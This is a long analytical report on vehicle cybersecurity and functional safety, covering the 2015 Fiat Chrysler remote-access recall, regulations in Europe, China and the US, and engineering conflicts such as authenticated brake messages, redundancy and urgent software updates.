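As part of the remedy, measures in the mobile network began to block remote access on the day of the filing and required no action from owners, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. These measures did not close other routes into the car, so the company also sent owners a USB device with a software update they could install themselves.

FCA US was reluctant to call the flaw a defect. In its press statement, the company said that "no defect has been found" and presented the recall as a precaution. But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, it wrote that it had decided that a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety" existed. Federal rules require a company to include that sentence when it carries out a safety recall.

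NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall is adequate. The opening form listed zero complaints, crashes, injuries and deaths. Its only entry was the public demonstration, recorded under "Other". The company and the agency both acted without waiting for someone to be harmed. Once someone had shown that a stranger could take control from the driver, that possibility was enough to make the flaw a safety defect.

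NHTSA set out its reasoning more fully in a draft enforcement bulletin in April 2016, which suggested that a vulnerability giving remote access to braking, steering or acceleration could be a safety defect even if nobody had yet exploited it. The draft listed factors to weigh, including the expertise and equipment an attacker would need, how much about the system was public, and the window of opportunity. NHTSA was borrowing from security practice here, since these are close to the factors that security engineers use to rate attack feasibility in a TARA, and ISO 26262 does not include them.

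The recall form did not suit a software flaw well. FCA US's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) put the number of vehicles at 1,416,903 and estimated that 1 percent of them had the defect. An estimate like that makes sense for a part that is faulty in some cars and sound in others, but it is hard to see what 1 percent could mean for a flaw in software that the cars had in common.

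FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had fixed about 75 percent of the vehicles by the end of April 2016, nine months after the filing, and 98.6 percent by July 2017. A second recall on the same subject covered 7,810 more vehicles, and the company had fixed 96 percent of them by October 2016, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016). The case is weaker as a legal precedent because the company filed the recall itself, so NHTSA never had to persuade a court that a security flaw can be a safety defect.

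### China's standard and the American ban on Chinese software

China, like Europe, requires approval before sale, but its rules specify more of the details. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024), or GB 44495, took effect on 1 January 2026 for new vehicle types and applies two years later to types already on sale. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment. It also sets technical requirements and test methods for outside connections, communications, updates and data, so a Chinese laboratory has less freedom than a European authority to choose what to test.

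Two companion standards, one on software updates and the other on data recorders for automated driving, took effect on the same day, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*. IGARR's *China* (2025), a bulletin on vehicle approval rules, reports that China's certification authority has since added GB 44495 to the standards behind its compulsory product certification. China's functional safety standard, adapted from ISO 26262, is only recommended. A manufacturer in China must therefore secure the network that carries brake messages, but the law does not require it to follow the general standard for guarding against faults in the brakes.

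A US Department of Commerce rule on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025 on national security grounds and in effect since 17 March 2025, bans certain software and hardware from companies with links to China or Russia. It covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world, such as the telematics unit, and the software for automated driving at Level 3 and above. The software ban starts with model year 2027, so it already applies to 2027 models that went on sale in 2026. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030.

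The department worried that a hostile government could collect data from American cars or control them remotely, which is also a safety concern. But the rule restricts software based on who made or controls it, regardless of how well it was built. A manufacturer can comply by switching to a supplier from another country, even if that supplier's code has more security flaws. NHTSA's defect powers would still apply to the new software.

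### The new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted two texts on automated driving with largely the same content: UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and global technical regulation No. 26, for countries such as the United States that do not. Neither is yet binding on manufacturers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted entry into force within about a month, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation has force only in countries that write it into their own law.

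Both texts ask the manufacturer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The forum's Japanese co-chair said the texts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The security requirements are largely unchanged. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, another vehicle-security company, describes cybersecurity in the new texts as a duty over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) outlined the draft for public comment under six headings, none of them about cybersecurity.

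The reporting duties do connect safety and security. The draft guidance on the new rules lists the security incidents manufacturers must report, and the list included the compromise of a control unit that matters for safety. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace this entry with any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. If the forum accepts that wording, a manufacturer would have to report a serious weakness in the brake controller before anyone had exploited it, which would write the reasoning behind the Fiat Chrysler recall into the guidance.

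China is preparing national rules that, its representative told the UN working group, build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026) reports a new standard for cars and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 that includes both a safety case and conformity tests.

In the United States, NHTSA also plans to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported in June. A vehicle without a pedal has to provide all of its own protection against a false braking command. The Unified Agenda, the federal list of planned rules, also includes a rulemaking on how to assess the safety of automated driving, with objective and repeatable tests of driving behaviour. Such tests can show how a vehicle handles a junction, but a regulator can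 learn little from them about how it would respond to a forged command.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The best argument for type approval is that one software flaw can expose a whole fleet at once. Bad brake hoses fail one at a time, so the early failures warn the manufacturer. A system that waits for software defects to appear relies on the first person to find one being well-intentioned, as the researchers were in 2015. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to look for weaknesses beforehand, and its list includes unnecessarily open internet ports, which is close to what went wrong in the Jeep. An authority might still not have caught the flaw, because it checks only a sample of the protections and relies heavily on the manufacturer's own account of the risks.

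A manufacturer with a valid certificate and a complete risk assessment can still sell a dangerous vehicle, because someone may invent an attack that no list included. Defect law covers that vehicle anyway. It also lets the manufacturer issue a security fix without going back to an approval authority. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every change that affects the type's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can ask for more tests, which is awkward when a fix is urgent. However, defect law does not cover a flaw that exposes an owner's movements but cannot cause a crash. Recalls can also be slow to reach vehicles, and about a quarter of the recalled Fiat Chrysler vehicles were still waiting for their update after nine months.

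The two approaches are compatible, since European authorities can also order recalls and American defect law does not in principle rule out a minimum security standard. Approval alone seems weakest for old cars. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles of an approved type until none are left in use, but the authority's main sanction is to withdraw the approval, which has little effect on a company that has stopped making the car. Governments have noticed the problem. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 request for guidance on the legal basis of duties that continue after production ends, with Regulation 155 among the examples. American law is clearer, since it entitles owners to a free repair for 15 years after the first sale.

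## Why protection against faults does not protect against an attacker

A braking system can meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still brake on an attacker's command. In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) attribute this gap to the scope of functional safety standards, which cover failures and some foreseeable misuse but not deliberate abuse. They wrote before the second edition of ISO 26262 came out, but it has the same limit.

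They also tried to close the gap by widening a safety analysis to include people who misuse the system. They used a safety standard for machinery to analyse a group of mining vehicles, some of which an operator above ground can drive remotely. They easily found hazards that the ordinary procedure had missed because their causes did not count as failures. However, they studied only this one case and do not report how many new hazards they found. Adding attackers to a list of causes is also easier than dealing with the assumptions safety engineers make about probability, driving situations, messages and drivers, each of which an attacker can break.

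### Failure rates and independent channels

The ASIL D hardware target is fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million operating hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers often meet it with two channels arranged so that both must fail before anyone is in danger. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the car checks both at the start of every one-hour trip. The chance that a particular channel fails during the trip is 10⁻⁵, and the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times lower than the target.

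This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one failure in a hundred comes from something that affects both channels, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 10⁻⁷, ten times worse than the target. ISO 26262 requires safety engineers to look for such common causes. It also lets them split a strict requirement between two parts and develop each to a lower ASIL, provided the parts are sufficiently independent.

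If both channels run the same code, a software flaw is a common cause of failure that an attacker can trigger at will. Anyone who can exploit the flaw in one channel can exploit it in the other, so once the first is compromised, the chance of losing the second is close to 1. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, point out that what engineers may assume about independence depends on whether the two implementations are identical or different.

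Different implementations help against an attacker, but less than the safety calculation suggests, because the probabilities of random faults multiply while the attacker's effort only adds up. In that calculation, the second channel divided the risk from random faults by 100,000. The forged brake request in the earlier example scored 18 points, a medium feasibility. If the attacker also had to defeat a second, different channel that took another month, one expert working alone would need two months, and the score would rise to 31, a very low feasibility. Two specialists working in parallel could still finish in one month, and the score would rise only to 20, a low feasibility.

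Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to find which combinations of failures lead to a dangerous event. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) point out in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* that a safety engineer can usually tolerate a combination of two very unlikely failures, but a security engineer can read the same diagram as a list of things to attack, which makes it useful for planning tests. The probabilities in the tree don't apply to attacks, because they describe how often parts fail, not how often people attack. The paper concludes that purely quantitative safety arguments "no longer make sense" once attacks are taken into account.

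Dantas and Nigam's headlamp example shows how this can mislead a team. A control unit switches the headlamps by sending commands over a CAN bus. They leave a failure of that channel out of the safety analysis because it is so unlikely. But an intruder who can reach the bus can easily make the channel fail, so the security analysis has to include that failure.

Protection against faults can also give an attacker a new target. An airbag that fires in a parked car could hurt a child, so designers may require both a crash sensor and a gyroscope to indicate a crash before it fires. A component called a voter compares the two signals to protect against a single faulty sensor. Nigam and colleagues explain that an attacker could tamper with the voter to fire the airbag, or disable the voter so that the airbag does not fire in a real crash.

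Some safety chips run the same calculation on two processor cores and compare the results, which is called lockstep. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, cite research in which lockstep chips certified to ASIL D proved susceptible to deliberately induced faults. The certificates concern accidental faults, which the chips may handle very well, so this finding does not make the certificates wrong.

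### What happens when someone chooses the moment

The exposure rating lowers the ASIL when a dangerous situation is rare. Dantas and Nigam rate headlamps that go out during night driving as S3 for severity, E3 for exposure and C3 for controllability. These add up to 9, which is ASIL C. If the team narrows the case to driving on an unlit mountain bend in fog, which most drivers do less than once a year, the exposure falls to E1.

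| Cause and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault during ordinary night driving | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Random fault on the foggy bend | S3 | E1 | C3 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Attacker who waits for the foggy bend | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The crash is the same in the last two rows. Exposure stands for the chance that the car is in the dangerous situation when the malfunction occurs. If the malfunction is random, the share of driving time spent in that situation is a good estimate of this chance. If an attacker chooses the moment, the chance approaches 1, and the situation belongs in the highest exposure class however rare it is.

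Exposure statistics can describe ordinary driving accurately without indicating when an attacker will act. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a catalogue in which the German car industry association, the VDA, uses statistical data to assign exposure classes to typical driving situations. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) recommends taking exposure values from such tables for a wide range of scenarios.

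The last row is an illustration, since ISO 26262 has no procedure for rating exposure to an attacker. Rating every exposure E4 would be a poor rule because many more malfunctions would end up at ASIL C or D, and engineers would lose a way to decide which ones deserve the most work. An attacker who doesn't know the car's location or speed can't wait for the bend, so the attack is no more likely than a random fault to happen there. An attacker who has broken into the telematics unit may know both.

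Timing matters less if the attack reaches many cars at once. Suppose 50,000 cars of one model are being driven and the dangerous situation takes up 0.1 percent of driving time. At any moment about 50 of them are in that situation, so an attacker who disabled all the headlamps together would not need to choose the moment.

Even without an attacker, a serious hazard can receive a low rating because exposure to it is low. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) applies the ISO 26262 ratings to evasive manoeuvres by automated vehicles. Some of the hazardous scenarios received ASIL A or no ASIL because they are so rare, although the function exists for rare events. The paper concludes that the ASIL could not determine the safety goal. The low rating would be even harder to defend if an attacker could also cause the emergency.

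### Checksums and authentication codes

Many safety-related messages in a car carry a checksum, a short value that the sender calculates from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. The simplest kind adds up the numbers in the message, divides the sum by 256 and keeps the remainder, which fits into eight bits.

Suppose a message contains the numbers 40 and 100, and its checksum is their sum, 140. If electrical interference changes the 100 to 108, the receiver calculates 148 and discards the message. An 8-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so a completely scrambled message has a 1 in 256 chance of matching its checksum by chance. Carmakers more often use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is better at catching the clusters of neighbouring errors that interference tends to cause.

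An attacker can calculate the same checksum for a false message. If the false numbers are 40 and 250, the total is 290, and dividing by 256 leaves a remainder of 34. A message with 34 attached passes the check, so the detection rate falls from 99.6 percent to zero. A longer checksum would not help. With 32 bits, a scrambled message would pass about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but an attacker's message would still always pass, because nothing in the calculation is secret.

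A message authentication code adds a secret key to the calculation. Without the key, an attacker has to guess the code, and longer codes take longer to guess. An attacker who could try 100 messages a second would get one accepted after about 2.6 seconds on average if the code had 8 bits. A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values, so the average would be nearly two days. The code also has to cover something that changes with every message, such as a counter, or an attacker could record a genuine message and send it again later.

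Authentication shows that the sender holds the key, but not that the sender is behaving properly. If an attacker takes over the driver-assistance unit, its false brake requests will carry valid codes. Control units that verify a message often hold the same key as the unit that sent it, so an attacker who takes over a receiver may also be able to forge messages.

Nigam and colleagues note that a message with an authentication code does not need a CRC, since the code also detects accidental corruption. That is reasonable for a long code. A short code may miss an error of any kind, while a CRC always catches some kinds, including every single-bit error, so a safety engineer might sensibly keep both.

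### What the rating assumes about the driver

Under ISO 26262, the team rates controllability on the assumption that the driver is fit to drive, has a licence and takes due care. The team also normally considers one malfunction at a time, with the rest of the car working.

In Dantas and Nigam's example, a car that switches to low beam for no reason is "normally controllable" (C2) because the driver can slow down until the shorter beam is enough. To do that, the driver has to notice the change and have a working speedometer and brakes. A single random fault would probably not affect the speedometer or brakes, but an attacker who controlled several units could interfere with them at the same moment as the headlights. An event that nine in ten drivers could handle might then become one that few could. With S1 and E4 unchanged, a move from C2 to C3 raises the result from ASIL A to ASIL B. If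 the driver crashed at a higher speed, the severity would also rise.

This is a difference of degree, since one fault can also disable several functions that share a control unit. Manufacturers make such a fault more likely when they move many functions onto a central computer. But an attacker can choose the combination of failures that is hardest to handle, including one that no team thought to try in a simulator.

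Controllability also depends on other people, such as a following driver who brakes in time. An attack that affects several cars in the same traffic makes that help less reliable. In a Level 4 vehicle with nobody at the wheel, the team has little reason to rate the hazard as controllable.

### How safety measures restrict an attacker

Safety engineering can still help against attackers, because limits on what a function may do apply no matter who gives the command. If the brake unit accepts only gentle braking requests from the driver-assistance unit, the worst collision that a false request could cause might fall from S3 to S1. In the motorway example, the ASIL would then drop from C to A, and the security team's safety impact rating from severe to moderate. The limit would reduce the risk from both faults and attacks, but it would also weaken emergency braking.

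Plausibility checks are less dependable. Dantas and Nigam, drawing on earlier work, estimate that such checks can detect about 95 percent of failures. This cuts the number of undetected random failures to a twentieth, but an attacker can look for commands that fall in the remaining 5 percent. The check still rules out the most implausible commands, but engineers cannot treat 95 percent as the chance of stopping an attack.

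A steering command that passes the plausibility check can still be dangerous. Lane keeping needs small steering corrections, so the steering unit has to accept them. At 108 km/h, a car pointing one degree off the lane's direction drifts sideways by about half a metre a second. If it has 0.9 metres to spare, it reaches the lane marking in about 1.7 seconds. Safety then depends on the driver correcting the drift. An attentive driver normally would, and a cap on the motor's torque ensures that the driver is strong enough to do so.

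Nobody can rewrite a mechanical fallback over a network. A steering column still turns the wheels when the electronics are off. Hydraulic brakes are more complicated because their fluid passes through valves that the brake control unit operates. An attacker who controls that unit could stop it from moving to the safe state in which the pedal still works the brakes. The fallback therefore protects best when a separate device can force the unit into its safe state. In a steer-by-wire car, engineers must replace the column with redundant electronic channels, so it matters more whether those channels share a weakness.

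### How security ratings age

Security engineers expect their feasibility ratings to go out of date. Breier and Hou show how much a rating can change, using a physical attack that defeats a control unit's check on its own software. They rate the attack with the points method in the annex to ISO/SAE 21434, for a unit that has no specific protection against it.

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
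| The first to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| Someone who repeats it on their own car or a spare unit | 11 | High |
| Someone who repeats it with workshop access | 15 | Medium |
| Someone who repeats it and must remove and refit the unit unnoticed | 21 | Low |

The fall from 27 to 11 comes entirely from time. Developing the attack takes up to six months, which scores 17, while repeating it takes up to a week, which scores 1. If the impact is major, the risk value in the example matrix rises from 1 to 4 for the same weakness in an unchanged unit. Vehicles can be in service for well over a decade, which is long enough for somebody to publish a method.

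The other two methods in the annex give more stable answers, but only because they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, whatever the unit's defences. A key that anyone could read through an open test port gets the same rating as one inside a chip that a laboratory has evaluated, even if the manufacturer uses the exposed key in every car it sells.

AI systems that find software flaws could make ratings go out of date faster. VicOne's *Prerequisites for Vulnerability Management in Automotive Cybersecurity in the AI Era* states that AI has drastically cut the time and cost of turning a published flaw into working demonstration code, and that generative AI now significantly affects the feasibility of attacks. Upstream's *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities* adds that carmakers may have to support systems that have been in production for 10 to 15 years and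 cannot patch them as easily as a website. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but Delorme (2026), in *L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture*, reports a similar warning from Keiji Yamamoto of Toyota, who chairs a committee of the Japanese carmakers' association. He said the most advanced AI models had sharply increased the threat.

The points method can show how AI tools might affect a rating. In the brake request example, suppose AI tools cut the work from a month to a week and allowed a proficient person to do what used to require an expert. The total would fall from 18 to 12, raising the feasibility from medium to high and the risk value from 4 to 5. These figures are calculated from the scale, not measured in a real attack.

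Yamamoto was also concerned that developers who have an advanced AI model analyse a vehicle's software may expose its weaknesses, which makes keeping the code confidential a security matter in itself. Confidentiality also affects the rating, since the points method gives credit for design information that attackers do not have. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. Baldwin (2026), in *AI scares and excites cybersecurity professionals at WCX*, reports that vehicle-security professionals at an SAE International conference discussed how their work was about to become both easier and harder.

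Smartcard evaluators rate the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, a distinction that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make. Breier and Hou want carmakers to rate physical attacks by the effort of repeating a known method, unless evidence shows that each unit would need fresh work. They would give a unit no credit for resisting serious unpublished attacks until the supplier produced an evaluation. The carmaker would reopen its decision whenever someone published an attack on the same family of components. Under this rule, some attacks that nobody ever develops would get a high rating, and suppliers would have to pay for tests to lower it.

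## Where safety and security requirements conflict

A cap on steering torque protects a driver against both faults and attackers, but other measures reduce one risk while increasing the other. For example, a car that unlocks its doors after a crash lets rescuers in, but it may also let in a thief who can imitate a crash.

### Four ways that safety and security affect each other

Researchers often sort these effects into the four kinds described in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes et al., 2015). Kriaa (2016) credits the classification to earlier work by Pietre-Cambacedes in a doctoral thesis. The survey covered industrial plants, but all four kinds also occur in vehicles.

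- Conditional dependency means that one depends on the other. As Nigam and colleagues point out, nobody can call an airbag safe if an intruder can easily fire it. Security can also depend on safety. Kriaa describes a crisis after an accident in which safety alarms take priority on the operators' screens and hinder the detection of an intrusion. A dashboard that gave crash warnings priority could hide an intrusion warning in the same way.
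- Mutual reinforcement means that a measure for one also helps the other. If a central computer keeps the music software out of the braking software's memory, neither a programming mistake nor a compromised music app can corrupt the braking data. Nasser (2023), in *Automotive Cybersecurity Engineering Handbook*, lists this separation as one of three main areas of overlap. The others are protecting data integrity, and detecting and recovering from a loss of availability.
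- Antagonism means that the requirements conflict. Kriaa retells a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its doors unlocked if the car rolled over, and the car detected a rollover from weight on its roof, so pressure on the roof was enough to open it.
- Independence means that neither affects the other. A second, identical brake controller protects against random hardware faults but does nothing for security, because it has the same weaknesses as the original. Kriaa thinks such cases are worth identifying, since a team might otherwise assume that a safety assessment will uncover a security risk.

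Whether a security measure reinforces or opposes safety depends on the situation. A message authentication code reinforces safety when it exposes a corrupted message, but opposes it when a genuine brake request fails the check. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, concluded that the exact nature of the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood". Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list areas where the two tend to conflict in safety-critical systems of any kind, but warn that a listed conflict need not arise in every system.

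### Failing safe and failing secure

Engineers often discover a conflict when deciding what a system should do after a failure. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (Le Guernic, 2014) defines a fail-safe system as one that still meets its safety requirements after a fault, and a fail-secure system as one that still meets its security requirements. An electromagnetic lock that opens when the power fails is fail-safe because people can escape, while one that stays locked is fail-secure.

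Engineers can avoid some conflicts between safety and security by applying the requirements to different parts of a system. In a building, the office doors can open in a power cut while the safes holding secret documents stay locked. In a car, the doors should unlock after a crash, but the chip that stores the car's secret keys should still protect them. This approach does not work when the requirements conflict over a single action, such as whether a brake unit should carry out a particular request.

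Le Guernic's definitions cover faults but not active attackers, so a lock that opens in a power cut counts as fail-safe even if a burglar can cut the power.

According to Kriaa, office computing prioritizes confidentiality, then integrity, then availability, while industrial control systems reverse the order because an unexpected shutdown can injure people. Neither order suits brakes well, because braking at the wrong moment and failing to brake can both kill someone.

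### A brake request that fails its check

Safety and security requirements can conflict when the driver-assistance unit requests full braking but the brake unit finds that the message authentication code is wrong. The safety team wants the car to brake because the request may be genuine, while the security team wants the brake unit to ignore it because a code protects nothing if the unit acts on messages that fail the check. The brake unit cannot tell from the message alone whether someone forged it, electrical interference damaged it, or the two units had different values for the counter that the code covers.

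AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes common software standards for control units, mostly prioritises security. Its *Requirements on Secure Onboard Communication* requires that the software not pass on a message that fails verification. The software must instead send a notification, which other software can use to enter a fail-safe mode. However, AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* lets a company configure the software to pass on messages that fail verification.

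A car is travelling at 72 km/h when its brake unit receives a braking request that may be genuine or forged. If the request is genuine, there is an obstacle 50 metres ahead that the driver has not seen. If it is forged, the road ahead is clear and a lorry is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The brake unit can reject the request, accept it and brake at 8 m/s², or fall back to a reduced function that brakes at only 3 m/s². In this example, the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s².

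| Response to the failed request | If it was genuine | If it was forged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The car hits the obstacle at 72 km/h unless the driver brakes | Nothing happens |
| Accept | The car stops after 25 metres | The lorry hits the car at about 52 km/h |
| Reduced function | The car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h unless the driver brakes harder | No collision, but the gap narrows to about 12 metres |

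These figures are calculated from the equations of motion, not measured in a test. For example, the car starts at 20 m/s. After it has travelled 50 metres while decelerating at 3 m/s², the square of its speed is 20² − 2 × 3 × 50 = 100, so it is travelling at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

Accepting a request that fails its check would be best if every failure were an accident. But an attacker who learns that the brake unit acts on failed messages can send as many as they like. Test records of how often genuine messages fail are therefore a poor basis for choosing the rule, because they would not predict what happens once it is in place.

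The reduced function has the least serious worst case in this example. It is a poorer choice if the driver is attentive, because a driver who sees the obstacle can brake fully whatever the unit does, and rejecting a forged request does no harm. It also lets an attacker slow the car at any time. Engineers could limit how long the reduced braking lasts, but the limit would also apply in a real emergency.

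AUTOSAR's rules reduce the number of genuine messages that fail. If the two units' counters are out of sync, the receiver can work out the next few counter values and try again, up to a limit set by the company. Each extra attempt gives a forged code another chance to match. In the earlier example of a 24-bit code, an attacker who sent 100 messages a second would succeed after nearly two days on average. If the receiver checked each message against five counter values, the average would fall to about nine hours.

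The check must also finish in time for the brakes to respond, and AUTOSAR requires the extra processing time to be predictable. Menon and Vidalis describe a related conflict. Security engineers may add random delays to a calculation so that an attacker can't work out the key from its timing, while safety engineers need to know the longest the calculation could take. A strict upper limit on the delay would satisfy the safety team if the team counted the full limit against the fault-tolerant time interval, but the brakes would then have less time to respond.

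These measures don't help if an attacker can make genuine braking requests fail. In a car with a driver, the attacker could disable emergency braking. In a Level 4 car with nobody to press the pedal, rejecting every request would leave the car without its normal brakes. It therefore needs another trusted way to stop.

### A safe state that an attacker can trigger

Safety engineers usually want a system to enter its safe state when in doubt. For example, turning off anti-lock braking unnecessarily does little harm, whereas leaving a faulty system on could cause a crash. Security engineers treat the loss of a function as damage in itself, because an attacker may want to cause it. Von Wedel and Arndt (2018) warn in *Safe and Secure Development* that attackers might trigger safety mechanisms to disrupt a vehicle's functions.

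A more sensitive shutdown trigger catches more faults but also gives an attacker more ways to set it off. Even if the shutdown command is authenticated, an attacker can still cause a shutdown by imitating a fault, for example by blocking messages.

The safe state for a driverless car may mean stopping the whole vehicle. In automated valet parking, a car that stops because it has detected damage or misuse mainly blocks other cars. On a motorway, a stopped car is a hazard, and an attacker who could stop many cars of the same model at once could block a road that ambulances need.

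Engineers can reduce the need for a complete stop by designing functions to keep working after a fault. Dantas and Nigam distinguish three kinds of function. A fail-silent function shuts down so that its wrong results don't spread. A fail-safe function also switches to a safe state. A fail-operational function keeps working at the same level of safety after a specified number of faults. They say that lane keeping typically has to meet ASIL D requirements after at least one fault. With a fail-operational design, an attacker who triggers one shutdown does not stop the car.

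An attacker may be able to trigger a fault that forces the car into its minimal risk condition. The car still needs that condition to handle such faults, but engineers can make the stop less dangerous, for example by keeping enough steering and braking to reach the hard shoulder.

### Spare channels and extra ways in

A fail-operational function needs at least one spare channel. Menon and Vidalis describe using several different systems as a basic principle of safety engineering, because then no single failure is enough to cause disaster. To a security engineer, each extra channel adds software that may have flaws, and channels from different companies also add suppliers through which an attacker might get in. Safety engineers also try to avoid complicated supply chains, but they do not give this priority over having different channels.

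A spare channel can help or harm security, depending on how the design combines the channels. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100,000 chance per trip of wrongly demanding braking, and the same chance of failing to demand it when necessary. The table compares the effects of random faults with those of an attacker who can take over channels, assuming the channels fail independently and run different software.

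| Arrangement | Chance of unwanted braking per trip | Chance of failing to brake | Channels an attacker needs to force braking | Channels an attacker needs to prevent braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| Two, either can brake | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2 |
| Two, both must agree | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 1 |
| Three, majority decides | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 | 2 |

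If either of two channels can apply the brakes, the car is much less likely to lose its brakes, but an attacker who wants to force braking can do so by compromising either one. If both channels have to agree, forcing braking is harder, but an attacker can prevent braking by disabling either one. A majority vote among three channels protects best against both random faults and attackers. It also requires the most software, and the table leaves out the voter, which is another target.

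Menon and Vidalis propose defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, as a general way to settle such conflicts. Engineers choose the measure that one discipline needs, then add a layer to make up for the weakness it creates in the other. For example, they could keep two different braking channels but connect only one to the network that the telematics unit can reach. An intruder on that network would then have no direct route to the other channel. The principle seems sensible, but Menon and Vidalis do not test it and leave a case study for future work. The extra layers also add complexity, which safety engineers try to avoid, and they need room on the car's computers. According to von Wedel and Arndt, safety and security mechanisms can already compete for processing power and memory.

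### Fixing quickly or testing again

When someone finds a flaw in a brake unit's software, the security team wants to install a fix before anyone exploits the flaw, but the safety team wants to test the fix thoroughly first, because a mistake in it could cause a crash even without an attack. Menon and Vidalis note that safety rules require engineers to recheck any change to a safety-critical system, as strictly as the system's importance demands. Even updating the list of messages that a gateway allows through counts as a software change.

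They find the same conflict inside the company. Safety engineers try not to change their development tools during a project, so an attacker who knows the tools won't be updated for several years has plenty of time to find a way in.

Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020) say in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* that repeating every check after each update would be impractical. They cite a claim that changing a single line of code in aviation can cost millions of dollars. They propose writing the security argument in a precise logical language, so that automated tools can find the parts an update affects and engineers only have to redo those. If, for illustration, writing a fix took two weeks and full testing took ten, cutting testing to two weeks would shorten the wait from twelve weeks to four. They demonstrate the method on a headlamp example, not a production car.

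Testing only what has changed is safe if the rest of the system is unaffected. Similarly, Menon and Vidalis point out that modular safety cases, in which engineers build the safety argument one component at a time, hold only if the components do not interfere with each other. A security flaw can let one component interfere with another, so the team may have to re-examine its assumptions about separation when it is short of time.

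ISO 24089, the 2023 standard on software update engineering, gives companies a process for managing updates. It covers the organisation, the project, the servers that deliver updates, the vehicle, the update package and the rollout campaign. UN Regulation 156 sets legal requirements for software updates. A company that follows the ISO process must still decide when the risk of delaying a brake update for more testing outweighs the risk of releasing it with a fault.

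A manufacturer can sometimes put off that decision by changing something outside the car, such as the mobile network in the 2015 Fiat Chrysler recall. This works only when the manufacturer or its mobile network provider controls the connection the attacker needs.

The timing of an update also depends on the owner. A brake unit may not work while it is installing new software, so the car has to be parked, and the flaw remains for as long as the owner postpones the update. iTeh's *February 2026* (2026), a standards seller's summary of new publications, describes ISO/TS 20003, a specification for what the car shows and asks during an over-the-air update, including permissions, progress, failures, low batteries and accidental activation. Clear messages should persuade more owners to install a fix promptly, but they don't settle whether a manufacturer should install an urgent brake fix without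 the owner's consent.

### Access for rescuers and repairers

Rescuers have to open a damaged car quickly and cannot be expected to log in first. Kolb and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where passwords protect patients' records but get in the way during emergencies. Any method that lets a stranger in without identification may also let in a thief. In the story about the luxury car, a single, easily imitated sign of a crash was enough to unlock the doors.

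Designers can require two sensors, such as a rollover sensor and a crash sensor, to agree before the doors unlock. This makes the unlocking harder for a thief to trigger but also less reliable in a real crash. If each sensor independently missed 1 percent of serious crashes, requiring both would leave the doors locked in about 2 percent of them, compared with 0.01 percent if either sensor were enough. The safety team would probably accept some thefts to avoid trapping people, especially because a thief can also break a window.

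Repairers need access that attackers could also use. In Dantas and Nigam's headlamp example, the diagnostic connector reaches the headlamp control unit through a gateway, and a garage may need that route to update the software. If a mechanic can't read a fault code, a dangerous fault may stay in the car. But an attacker who plugs a device into the same connector could use the same route to interfere with the headlamps.

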